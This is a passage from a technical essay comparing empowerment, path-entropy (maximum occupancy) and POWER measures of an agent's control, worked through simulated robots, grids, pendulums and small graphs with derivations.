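The third simulation uses a four-legged robot that has no energy constraint but dies if it falls or jumps too high. In one half of an open plane, the simulation shifts each of 27 measurements of the robot's body up or down at random by a fixed percentage after every step. Without noise, the trained robots preferred neither half. With shifts of 1%, robots with $\beta = 0$ still showed no significant preference, but robots with a positive $\beta$ went to the noisy half. With shifts of 5% or 7%, which can more easily make the robot fall, robots with $\beta$ at or near zero avoided the noisy half. A higher $\beta$ again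 drew them towards it.

These robots survived for almost the whole of their 1,000-step episodes at every setting, so they could pursue noise without shortening their lives. The entropy bonus is the same for any shift above zero, because each measurement always has two equally likely values. The bonus therefore can't explain why the robots treated small and large shifts differently, but the risk to their future movement did change with the size of the shift.

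### Unpredictable animals and people

Another agent can also be a source of noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an owner and a randomly moving pet in a five-by-five arena. A fence down the middle column can confine the pet to one side. The owner can walk through the fence, and can open or close it with a lever in one corner. The owner's state includes the pet's position, so the pet's random movements count as state entropy.

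With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. With $\beta = 1$, the owner left the fence open almost all the time. A pet in the open has up to nine equally likely next squares, or 3.17 bits of entropy, while a pet behind the fence has at most six, or 2.58 bits. By leaving the fence open, the owner forgoes the variety that using the lever would add to its own actions.

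Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the owner's reason for giving the pet more freedom has nothing to do with the pet's interests. The pet's movements add entropy because the owner can't predict them, as a tumbling die would. If the pet always walked the same circuit, opening the fence would add no entropy, however much the pet enjoyed the walk.

Empowerment leads to very different behaviour around unpredictable neighbours. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani placed two circular agents on a flat plane. Each agent constantly accelerates and can only steer, by up to 45 degrees at a time. The agents bounce off each other if they collide. The first agent starts out heading north-east from various points, and the second starts north-east of most of those points and heads south-west. In one version the second agent steers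 at random, in another it goes straight ahead, and in a third it can't move. In the last two versions, the first agent's model of the world includes the second agent's course.

An earlier fast method for estimating empowerment in continuous worlds assumed the same noise in every state, so it couldn't distinguish a quiet place from a noisy one. Salge, Glackin and Polani removed that assumption. For each starting position, they simulated 625 four-step steering sequences ten times each. From these runs they calculated how strongly the first agent's steering, final position and final speed varied together, then computed the capacity of the resulting channel.

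Empowerment was the same everywhere the agents couldn't meet. Where they might or might not collide, it dropped substantially if the second agent steered at random, but only slightly if the second agent was predictable or fixed. Collisions alone had little effect because a predictable obstacle blocks some destinations, but the first agent's steering still determines where it ends up. If the second agent steers at random, the same steering sequence can lead to different places, depending on the bounce. When the agents started overlapping, empowerment could rise, because the elastic push between them gave the first agent extra speed that it could partly direct.

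A greedy controller then steered the first agent towards higher empowerment from a range of starting points. On most paths the agent collided with the predictable agent, and on only three did it collide with the random one. Salge and colleagues had not programmed it to avoid obstacles. They point out that the result depends on the simulation's physics. If collisions damaged its motors, the first agent would avoid predictable neighbours too. They also accept that a purpose-built algorithm would be better for avoiding collisions.

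The first agent senses only its own position and speed, so the second agent's wandering can affect those readings only through a collision. Adding a sensor for the second agent's position would make the first agent's observations much more random. Like the noise in Room M, the added readings wouldn't lower empowerment when the agents were too far apart to meet, because the readings would be independent of both the first agent's steering and its movement.

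What counts as noise also depends on the agent's knowledge. Salge and colleagues emphasise that even a fully deterministic neighbour is a source of noise if the agent's model can't predict its behaviour. They speculate that a walker who understood the people on a crowded shopping street could move closer to them without losing empowerment. This is a problem for an agent that maximises empowerment over a short horizon, because it avoids unpredictable things, even those it could learn to predict by spending time with them.

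Reducing noise raises empowerment. In the ring-shaped world of *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), typical two-step empowerment increased with each level of a skill that made the agent slip less. It collapsed as noise grew and repairs required more resources. Belikov suggests using this sensitivity to give agents a reason to recharge. If an agent's motors became erratic when its energy was low, its empowerment would fall, so an empowerment-driven agent would have a reason to recharge without any separate reward for food.

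### Replies from the path-entropy side

A supporter of the maximum occupancy principle can set $\beta$ to zero, which stops agents from seeking noise for its own sake, as it did with the cart and the quadruped. But the score still isn't sensitive to control, because the redundancy term remains. Suppose Rooms K and S never ended, so that each cell had four more buttons like the ones before it. An agent with $\beta = 0$ would be indifferent between a life in which every button worked and one in which none did.

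One could also remove useless actions from the list. If Room S had only one available action, "press something", its action entropy would be zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues already remove actions at walls, where their grid agents can't choose to walk into the wall, but not in the noisy room, where the agents kept a full set of ineffective moves. Removing those moves would mean checking which actions have different effects, which is the calculation that empowerment performs. A yes-or-no list is also a poor way to represent actions that work only some of the time, such as a push that fails 90% of the time.

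The other reply is that a far-sighted agent will avoid noise when noise is bad for it. This fits the noisy room, but it depends on something other than the noise, such as hunger or a falling pole, to make losing control harmful. In a safe place, looking further ahead makes noise more attractive. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$ must choose permanently between the endless versions of Rooms K and S. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the odds in favour of Room S are 1.9 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 274 to 1, because the agent gives weight to many more future steps of random variety.

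Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regard some attraction to noise as a point in the theory's favour, since people also prefer a noisy TV under particular conditions. But Salge and colleagues (2014) cite Martin Seligman's work on *learned helplessness*, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions have random effects or none, and can suffer psychologically if they have to stay in them. They also cite experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was high. These findings are compatible, since someone may enjoy watching random events that don't affect them and still hate a steering wheel that works at random. A single weight $\beta$ on all unpredictable transitions can't express both attitudes.

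The three rooms also show how closely a negative $\beta$ approximates empowerment. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, Rooms K, M and S score 2, 1 and −1 bits. The order now matches POWER's, but the scores still differ from empowerment. Room M loses 1 bit for noise that doesn't reduce the visitor's control. Room S falls below zero, the score of an absorbing state, so an agent that had to choose between Room S and immediate death would tend to choose death. Redundant actions still count in full, so a fourth room whose four buttons all opened the same cell would score 2 bits, as much as Room K.

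## Whether an option is an end state, a whole path or a plan that reacts

The measures treat options differently even without noise or useless buttons. On the endless dry floor, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares the agent can reach in $n$ steps. Path entropy is the logarithm of the number of $n$-step paths, $5^n$, if the agent is equally likely to pick each move.

| Steps | Squares within reach | Empowerment (bits) | Paths | Path entropy (bits) |
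|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 3,125 | 11.61 |
| 20 | 841 | 9.72 | about 95 trillion | 46.44 |

Each further step adds 2.32 bits of path entropy, however long the path already is. Empowerment grows much more slowly. Doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the number of reachable squares, which adds only about 2 bits of empowerment.

### Many routes to one place

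Suppose a traveller leaves a station through one of four alleys, which all open onto the same square, and then stays in the square for good. Over two steps, the traveller has 2 bits of path entropy and no empowerment. POWER gives the alleys some credit, because each alley has a reward of its own. With independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, the traveller gets the best of four alleys for one step and the square's reward ever after:

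$$\mathrm{POWER} = (1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac45 + \gamma\cdot\tfrac12.$$

This is 0.53 at $\gamma = 0.9$, compared with 0.50 for a station with a single alley. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is 0.65. The choice of route matters only in proportion to the time the traveller spends on it.

Whether the four alleys should count as separate options depends on what the options are for. Under the maximum occupancy principle, varied action is itself the goal, so the alleys are four options. Someone preparing for an unknown errand in the square could count them as one, since any alley will do.

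### Three graphs that trouble empowerment

Turner and colleagues use three small deterministic graphs to argue that empowerment can be a poor measure of control over the future. In the first, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps $n$ is even, so it does not converge as $n$ grows. An example is a train at a railway hub with four branch lines, where each line has one stop and the train must come straight back. Empowerment at the hub is 2 bits when $n$ is odd, because the train can be at any of the four stops, and 0 when $n$ is even, because the train is always back at the hub. POWER does converge, and with independent uniform rewards it approaches 0.65 at the hub as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

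The other two graphs have equal empowerment at every horizon. In a simple version, an agent passes through one of two middle states and then stays forever in one of two final states. In the restricted graph, the left middle state leads only to the left final state, and the right one only to the right. In the free graph, either middle state leads to either final state. In both graphs, the agent can reach two middle states after one step and two final states after two or more, so empowerment is always 1 bit.

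Turner and colleagues suppose that the left middle state and the right final state each have a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. The agent can collect both rewards in the free graph but has to give one up in the restricted graph, so POWER is lower in the restricted graph. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 2/3 in the free graph at any discount factor, while in the restricted graph it is 0.617 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.651 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The gap is smaller at $\gamma = 0.9$ because a patient agent cares little about a state it passes through once.

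They also suggest repairing this by measuring the capacity from the agent's actions to the whole paths that *stationary* policies produce. A deterministic stationary policy makes the same choice each time the agent is in a given state. At the hub, such a policy always sends the train down the same line, so there are four possible paths and the capacity is 2 bits at every horizon. Under this measure, the restricted graph has two paths (1 bit) and the free graph has four (2 bits).

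The repair therefore works on all three graphs, but Turner and colleagues still think POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it is built on optimal value. Someone who doesn't want to average over goals has no reason to accept that argument. The pair of graphs suggests a more concrete argument for POWER, which is that it reduces the free graph's advantage as the middle state becomes less important. Repaired empowerment always gives the free graph a full extra bit, even if the agent will spend one step in the middle state and a million in the final state.

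### Empowerment that counts paths

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt a version of empowerment that covers whole paths and lets the agent's choices depend on what has happened so far. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths, so on the endless dry floor it is 11.61 bits at five steps, the same as path entropy.

Counting paths also changes the result on the small grid with the pit. Ordinary two-step empowerment was the same on the north and south squares. But an agent on the north square, which borders the pit, has 13 distinguishable paths (3.70 bits), compared with 15 (3.91 bits) on the south square. So this version of empowerment, like path entropy, gives a lower value to a position next to a trap even when the agent could avoid it.

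Timing also affects the count of options. In the example where a robot can give a person control over either seven switches or four goals, the goals give the person 3.70 bits of empowerment. This is $\log_2 13$, because the person can reach any of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. Counting only end states would leave five outcomes for the goals, or 2.32 bits. The switches would drop from 9 bits to 6, since three steps can produce 64 different settings. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches under either count.

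### Separate windows for acting, waiting and observing

Ordinary empowerment links all of an agent's actions over some period to the single state at the end. Tiomkin and colleagues generalise it by separating the times at which the agent acts from the times at which it observes. The agent acts for $T_a$ steps, waits for $\Delta T$ steps, and then observes every state up to step $T_e$:

$$\mathcal{C}(x_0) = \max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{T_a-1})} I\big(A_0,\dots,A_{T_a-1};\,X_{T_a+\Delta T},\dots,X_{T_e}\,\big|\,x_0\big).$$

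Different windows give different measures:

| Measure | When the agent acts | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empowerment | Throughout | The final state |
| "Kicked" causal entropic forcing | At the first step only | The whole path that follows |
| Controlled Lyapunov exponents | At the first step only | One state after a very long wait |

The kicked version is related to Wissner-Gross and Freer's force, but it measures only how much the path depends on one initial action, so it subtracts variation that would have occurred anyway.

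A *Lyapunov exponent* is the rate at which paths from two almost identical starting conditions drift apart. A positive exponent means the gap grows exponentially. The controlled version includes only gaps that the agent can create by pushing the system. If the agent can push the system in every direction, the controlled exponent is equivalent to the ordinary one.

### How sensitivity becomes channel capacity

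To calculate these quantities for continuous systems, Tiomkin and colleagues assume that the agent's actions and the noise are small. They trace the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, then work out how far a small push would move it off that path. To do this, they multiply the push's immediate effect by a *Jacobian* matrix for each later step. A Jacobian lists how strongly each part of the next state responds to a small change in each part of the current one.

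Collecting these effects in a matrix $F$ gives

$$\delta x = F\,\delta a + \eta,$$

where $\delta a$ contains all the pushes, $\delta x$ all the observed deviations, and $\eta$ Gaussian noise. The choice of windows determines which rows and columns of $F$ to include.

The capacity follows in three steps:

1. Write $F$ as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $F = USV^{\mathsf T}$. The stretching factors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the *singular values* of $F$. In the rotated coordinates, each combined push affects one combined deviation and no other, so one complicated channel becomes several simple ones.
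2. Suppose that the noise is independent with variance $N$ in each direction, rescaling the observations first if necessary. A push of variance $\sigma_i$ in direction $i$ produces a signal of variance $s_i^2\sigma_i$, which carries $\frac12\log_2(1+s_i^2\sigma_i/N)$ bits.
3. Divide the agent's total budget $P$ among the directions so as to maximise the sum:

$$\mathcal{C} = \max_{\sigma_i\ge 0,\;\sum_i\sigma_i=P}\;\sum_i\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{s_i^2\,\sigma_i}{N}\right).$$

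(Tiomkin and colleagues print a single factor $\rho_i$ in place of $s_i^2/N$ and call it a singular value. The derivation gives the squared value divided by the noise variance.)

At the maximum, moving a little of the budget from one direction in use to another gains nothing. This gives $\sigma_i = \max(0,\,\mu - N/s_i^2)$, with $\mu$ chosen so that the shares add up to $P$. Engineers call this *water-filling*, because the budget spreads like water poured into a vessel whose floor has height $N/s_i^2$ in direction $i$. The water collects first where the floor is lowest, which is where the system responds most strongly.

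Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1 and the noise variance is 1, so the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A budget of 0.75 goes entirely to the more responsive direction and gives 1 bit. A budget of 2.75 raises the water level to 2. The more responsive direction then gets 1.75 of the budget and carries 1.5 bits, while the other gets 1 and carries 0.5 bits.

For a weak agent, empowerment measures how sensitive the system is to a push, which helps explain why so many of these experiments end with an upright pendulum. Suppose a small push adds one degree per second to the speed of a one-metre pendulum with all its mass at the end. Half a second later, the push has changed the angle by 0.73 degrees if the pendulum was upright, but by only 0.32 degrees if it was hanging, because gravity amplifies the push at the top and counteracts it at the bottom. If the noise is small and the agent observes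 only the angle, empowerment is about 1.2 bits higher when the pendulum is upright.

The calculation has to include noise in the agent's sensors. In the linear approximation, random pushes grow in the same way as the agent's own, so without sensor noise the amplification would largely cancel out.

### The same pendulum under three measures

Tiomkin and colleagues tested all three versions on a simulated pendulum with a horizon of 0.5 seconds. They limited the torque to 1 newton metre in either direction, because an agent with unlimited strength could force the pendulum upright directly. At each moment, the controller chose the action that most increased the score. Starting with the pendulum hanging down, it applied the maximum torque to swing the pendulum to the top. This took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 seconds with each of the other two versions. The controller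 then kept the pendulum upright with very small torques.

The score maps resembled the map that standard control methods produce from a reward designed for reaching the top. Controllers using ordinary empowerment also balanced both a pole on a cart and a double pendulum whose only motor is at the joint between its two parts.

These results support the link between empowerment and sensitivity, but they provide little evidence about which windows are best. The upright position is highly sensitive whether we measure the end state or the whole path, so a task that ends there can't distinguish between the measures. The experiment with "Lyapunov exponents" also used the half-second horizon rather than the infinite one in the definition.

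Another limitation of the method is that it examines only small variations around doing nothing, so it is less accurate for strong actions and still needs a separate rule to choose what the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) tries to solve both problems by examining variations around a planned sequence of actions, while improving the plan so that it leads towards states with higher empowerment.

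### Pressing a button before or after the light changes

All the calculations for the pendulum treat future pushes as fixed in advance, which is called *open-loop* control. In *closed-loop* control, the agent chooses each action after seeing what has happened. An agent that acts to increase open-loop empowerment still reacts, since it recalculates the score at every step, but the score leaves out its future ability to react.

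An example shows what this omits. A light turns red or green with equal probability, and a visitor presses one of two buttons. If the light is green, the first button leads to room A and the second to room B. If it is red, the first leads to B and the second to A. The visitor then stays in the room they enter.

If the visitor has to press a button before seeing the light, each button leads to each room half the time, so the choice of button carries no information about the room. A visitor who sees the light first can follow the plan "go to A" or the plan "go to B", and both always work, so the choice of plan carries 1 bit of information about the room.

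| | Presses before seeing the light | Presses after seeing the light |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the room (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity from actions to light and room (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Path entropy of light and room (bits) | 2 | 2 |
| POWER, very patient visitor | 1/2 | 2/3 |

POWER's definition already accounts for reacting, because a policy can assign different buttons to red and green. If the visitor presses the buttons equally often, path entropy is 2 bits in both cases. One bit comes from the light, which nobody controls, and the other comes from the room.

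The second row of the table shows a problem with counting whole paths. Someone who knows both the colour and the room can work out which button the visitor pressed, so the action leaves a full bit of evidence even when the visitor pressed blindly and couldn't choose the room. Recording the colour as part of the end state has the same effect, and raises open-loop empowerment from 0 to 1 bit. The repair that helped with Turner and colleagues' graphs can therefore make an agent appear to have control it doesn't have.

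Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a similar problem with two goals. An interface gives people what they want 90% of the time, and an observer of the outcome learns 0.9 bits about what they wanted. If someone swaps the two outcomes and people act as before, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but nobody gets what they want.

### Which way the information flows

Reacting also complicates the use of mutual information. If a visitor chooses a button in response to the light, the button and the light are related, but only because the light influenced the visitor. *Directed information*, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write the information from actions $A$ to observations $O$ as

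$$I(A_{1:n}\to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,O_i\,|\,O_{1:i-1}).$$

Directed information adds up, over all steps, the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation beyond what earlier observations provide. The ordinary mutual information between actions and observations equals directed information plus the information that flows from observations to later actions.

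In the light example, let $L$ be the colour, $X$ the button and $Y$ the room. The split is

$$I(X;L,Y) = I(X;Y|L) + I(L;X).$$

Suppose the visitor sees the light and goes to room A with probability $q$, whatever its colour. The left side is 1 bit for every $q$. If $q = 1/2$, the whole bit flows forward, from the button to the room. If $q = 1$, the whole bit flows backward, from the light to the button. At $q = 0.9$, 0.469 bits flow forward and 0.531 backward.

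A visitor who always gets to room A as intended therefore produces no forward information, however skilfully they react, so closed-loop empowerment, like the original version, takes the maximum over everything the agent could do. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with pointing out that directed information could simplify this calculation, and with an example in which feedback increases empowerment.

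Abel and colleagues extend the definition to any window of actions and any window of observations. Their version resembles the generalised empowerment used on the pendulum, but allows for feedback. Empowerment is zero if all the observations come before the actions. They call an agent's capacity to be shaped by what it observes *plasticity*, and prove that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. They also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The light example suggests why. The total there is fixed, so any part of the bit that describes how the light shaped the action can't also describe how the action shaped the room.

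### What reacting is worth

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built a world in which the open-loop assumption is especially harmful. A narrow corridor leads to an open area laid out like a chessboard. On half of its squares, only left and right are safe, and on the other half, only up and down. Any other action drops the agent into a trap that it rarely escapes. A safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

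An agent that observes its position can cross this area safely, but one that has fixed its moves in advance is in danger after the first failed move, because its next move will be wrong for its actual position. If safe moves failed one time in five, only a third of six-move plans would avoid the trap.

Gregor and colleagues calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for plans of one to six steps. It was low in the open area and fell as the plans grew longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. They argue that with closed-loop policies, empowerment in the open area instead grows with the square of the number of steps. They compare open-loop planning to crossing a city on a route fixed in advance, ignoring the traffic, and conclude that open-loop plans shouldn't be used even to measure empowerment.

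They also trained neural networks to reach as many different places as possible in grids where random pushes disturbed every step. The open-loop network saw only the start and end of each path. The table gives the approximate number of states each agent could reliably reach.

| World | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 10 squares wide | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open grid, 10 squares wide | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
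| Four rooms, 25 squares wide | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

These are estimates from trained networks, so some of the gap may come from how well each network learned. The exact calculations for the chessboard world avoid this problem, but that world was designed to make the point.

Being able to react also makes a spare route valuable, even to someone who doesn't enjoy variety. Suppose a traveller can stay at home or cross a river, and each bridge is closed one day in ten. With one bridge, empowerment over which bank the traveller ends up on is 0.76 bits. A second bridge adds nothing if the traveller must pick a bridge before leaving, since either one is closed one day in ten. If the traveller can see which bridges are open, and they close independently, the traveller can cross 99% of the time and empowerment rises to 0.96 bits. The second bridge therefore adds to empowerment without routes being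 counted separately, as long as the measure allows for plans that react.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, define a closed-loop version of empowerment, in which an agent chooses among whole policies rather than fixed sequences of actions. In deterministic worlds it equals the open-loop version, which uses fixed sequences. They accept that the open-loop version has worked well in many settings, but argue that it underestimates control where noise can push an agent into something irreversible. In their simulations of a windy bridge, a hallway with obstacles and a race with occasional hostile interference, agents using the closed-loop version handled disturbances better.

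Allowing for reactions can also make the calculation simpler. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that open-loop empowerment can't be built up from the values of neighbouring states, so they have to solve a separate problem for every state. The directed information from actions to the whole path can be built up in this way, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a recursion for it. For a fully observed world and a fixed number of steps, the maximum satisfies

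$$W_n(s) = \max_{p(a)}\Big[I(A;S'|s) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,W_{n-1}(s')\Big], \qquad W_0(s) = 0.$$

This has the same form as the equation for the maximum occupancy principle, with mutual information in place of entropy. If every available action leads with certainty to a different state, both equations give the logarithm of the number of paths over $n$ steps without discounting. They differ only because of noise and actions that duplicate one another.

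The lottery ticket problem remains, since a maximum over all reactive policies includes some that the agent could never find. Gregor and colleagues therefore count only the options that an agent knows how to use. But they add that the agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, not just those it controls best now. This requires estimating what it will be able to learn.

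## How the length of the horizon changes what each measure favours

Changing a measure's horizon can reverse its ranking of two positions, even if nothing is random and every action has a different effect. Suppose an agent can stand at one of two gates. The left gate opens directly onto eight cells. The right gate opens onto a corridor, where the agent must take two steps with no choice of direction before reaching 64 cells. In either case, the agent then picks one cell and stays there for good. The ranking depends on whether the wider choice outweighs the two-step delay.

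### Two gates, three answers

Empowerment at the left gate is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits for every horizon $n$, because the agent can be in any of the eight cells after one step and nothing changes afterwards. At the right gate, the agent can reach only one state after one step and only one after two, so empowerment is zero at both horizons. Empowerment there rises to $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits at $n = 3$ and stays the same for longer horizons. Empowerment therefore favours the left gate at horizons of one and two steps and the right gate at all longer ones. Path entropy over a fixed number of steps gives the same values if the agent picks among the cells with equal probability.

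The maximum occupancy principle replaces the fixed horizon with a discount factor. With its usual weights ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), it counts only the entropy of the agent's choices, and each gate gives the agent one choice to make. The left gate's choice contributes 3 bits immediately. The right gate's choice contributes 6 bits two steps later, which discounting reduces to $6\gamma^2$. The principle therefore favours the right gate when $6\gamma^2 > 3$, or $\gamma > \sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$.

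For POWER, let the rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best of eight draws averages 8/9, so the left gate scores 0.889 at any discount factor. At the right gate, the two corridor squares have rewards that average 1/2, and every later step brings the best of 64 draws, which averages 64/65. Weighting these by time gives

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\text{right}} = (1-\gamma^2)\cdot\tfrac12 + \gamma^2\cdot\tfrac{64}{65}.$$

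This exceeds 8/9 if $\gamma^2 > 65/81$, or $\gamma > 0.896$.

| $\gamma$ | Action entropy, left (bits) | Action entropy, right (bits) | POWER, left | POWER, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.50 | 0.889 | 0.621 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.94 | 0.889 | 0.737 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3.84 | 0.889 | 0.810 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 4.86 | 0.889 | 0.893 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5.88 | 0.889 | 0.975 |

For discount factors between 0.71 and 0.90, action entropy favours the 64 cells and POWER favours the 8, because the extra 56 cells affect the two scores differently. Action entropy is logarithmic, so going from 8 cells to 64 doubles the score, which outweighs a two-step wait unless the discount is steep. For POWER, the best of eight rewards is already close to the maximum. Having 64 cells adds only 0.096 to the reward of each step in the chosen cell, while each corridor step gives 0.389 less than a step in the best of the eight. The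 small gain has to continue for a long time to make up for the reward lost in the corridor.

Adding cells on the right sharpens the contrast. With 1,024 cells there, the switching point for action entropy drops to 0.55, and it keeps falling as more are added. The switching point for POWER drops only to 0.88, and adding more cells cannot bring it below that, because no reward can exceed 1.

The value of $\gamma$ at which POWER switches to the right gate depends on how rewards are distributed. The figure of 0.90 assumes uniform rewards, under which eight cells nearly always include a good one. Suppose instead that each state has a reward of 1 with probability 1/100 and otherwise 0. Eight cells then include a rewarding one only 7.7% of the time, compared with 47.4% for 64 cells, and POWER favours the right gate once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.38. When good outcomes are rare, having more cells to choose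 from is worth more, and POWER switches at a lower $\gamma$ than action entropy does.

### Very short horizons

At the shortest horizons, the three measures favour nearly the same states in a deterministic world. If an agent can move to any of $k$ different states (counting the one it is in, if it can stay), one-step empowerment is $\log_2 k$. If each of those states has its own action, the best action entropy also approaches $\log_2 k$ as $\gamma$ approaches 0. In the same limit, POWER with uniform rewards approaches $k/(k+1)$, the average value of the highest reward among the $k$ states. All three therefore depend only on $k$ and increase with it. In a maze where the agent can stay put, POWER is close to 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 5/6 at a crossroads.

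Counting only immediate exits can miss nearby walls. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent locked in a room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. At the centre of our three-by-three grid, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits, the same as on the endless floor. Two-step empowerment is lower on the grid, where the agent can reach 9 squares, than on the floor, where it can reach 13.

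In continuous time, the shortest horizons don't even give a count of exits. The causal entropic force vanishes as its horizon $\tau$ shrinks to zero, and a short but nonzero horizon can still be too short to swing up a pole on a cart. Wissner-Gross and Freer found that the threshold is the time the pole needs to swing through a semicircle, which is about 1.2 seconds for a one-metre pendulum with all its mass at the end, released from the horizontal. Over a much shorter time, a few random kicks barely move the pole, so the simulated futures produce little force to swing it up.

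That threshold doesn't apply to all balancing tasks. The empowerment controller of Jung and colleagues swung up a one-metre pendulum while looking only 0.6 seconds ahead (three torques of 0.2 seconds each). Their motor turned the pendulum directly and the cart doesn't, so these results don't cleanly compare the measures. But empowerment can respond to how strongly the effect of a push is about to grow, well before the pendulum has completed a swing.

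Kappen raises a more basic doubt about lengthening $\tau$. In discrete time, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. If the noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same amount $h$, and the total over $T$ steps is

$$S(x_0) = T\,h$$

from any starting point $x_0$. The sum grows with the horizon but has no slope, so on this argument a longer horizon would never produce a force. The grid escapes the argument because its walls make the entropy of a step depend on the square: 2.32 bits at the centre and 1.37 in a corner for an agent that picks its five moves equally often. A longer horizon helps path entropy only if the variety of the steps differs from place to place.

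### When the horizon covers the whole room

At the other extreme, empowerment stops distinguishing between positions. On our grid, the number of reachable squares grows until it includes all nine:

| Steps | Centre (bits) | Middle of a side (bits) | Safe corner (bits) | Pit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 2.81 | 2.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0 |

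Once the agent can reach every square within the horizon, reaching them sooner does not raise its empowerment, which depends only on where it could be at the final step. This holds only if the agent can wait in place; otherwise the score can alternate forever as the horizon grows, as at the railway hub. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in their ten-by-ten maze. With 100 steps, the agent could reach every square from every other, so empowerment would be $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits everywhere and would give the agent no reason to move. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-powerful beings see no structure in the world and have to use limited avatars to interact with it meaningfully.

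However, the pit scores zero at every horizon. A long horizon removes the difference between states that can reach each other, but it still separates those states from a trap. That may be all that someone concerned with irreversible mistakes wants.

POWER flattens too, but gradually. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

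$$\big|\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \mathrm{POWER}(s',\gamma)\big| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

The reason is that an agent at $s$ can always step to $s'$ and then do whatever it would have done from there. For any one reward function, let $P(s)$ be the rescaled future reward that POWER averages. Taking the detour guarantees

$$P(s) \ge (1-\gamma)R(s') + \gamma P(s').$$

Subtracting both sides from $P(s')$ shows that $P(s')$ exceeds $P(s)$ by at most $(1-\gamma)\big(P(s') - R(s')\big)$. Both $P(s')$ and $R(s')$ lie between $b$ and $c$, so their difference is at most $c-b$. Swapping the states gives the same limit on how much $P(s)$ exceeds $P(s')$.

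With rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of such neighbours differs by at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. For squares further apart, we can add up the limits for each step between them. Opposite corners of an empty ten-by-ten room are 18 steps apart, so their POWER differs by at most 0.18 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.018 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Even a gap that small can determine where an agent goes if it always moves to the neighbour with the highest POWER, but errors in estimating POWER can hide the gap.

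The bound doesn't apply when a move can't be undone. On the grid with the pit, POWER approaches 9/10 on all eight safe squares as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because a patient agent can settle on the best of nine squares, and it stays at 1/2 in the pit. The right gate's lead over the left also grows towards 0.096 instead of shrinking. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER is continuous in $\gamma$ up to and including 1, so a state with strictly more POWER than another in the limit also has more for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1.

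### Why path entropy keeps growing

Path entropy has no ceiling of this kind. On the grid without its pit, if the agent picks its moves equally often, each extra step adds 1.72 bits on average in the long run, wherever the agent started. The centre leads a corner by 0.95 bits after one step, and this lead grows towards 1.63 bits as the starting position gradually stops affecting where the agent is. A position's advantage therefore shrinks towards zero as a share of the total, but not in bits. A rule that responds to the difference between two scores, as the causal entropic force does, would still distinguish between the positions at long horizons.

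Putting the pit back gives a less expected result. A randomly moving agent falls in sooner or later, and from then on its path has no more variety. How much path entropy it collects in total depends mostly on how long it lasts, which leads to a different favourite at different horizons:

| Starting square | 1 step (bits) | 8 steps (bits) | No limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 2.32 | 13.1 | 47.9 |
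| North or east (next to the pit) | 1.92 | 10.0 | 35.3 |
| South or west | 1.92 | 13.5 | 54.7 |
| South-west corner | 1.37 | 13.0 | 58.1 |

The centre scores highest up to six steps, the south and west squares from seven to twelve, and the south-west corner from thirteen onwards. The corner has the fewest distinct moves on the grid, but it's the farthest from the pit. Empowerment never produces this ranking, because it assumes the agent can avoid stepping into the pit.

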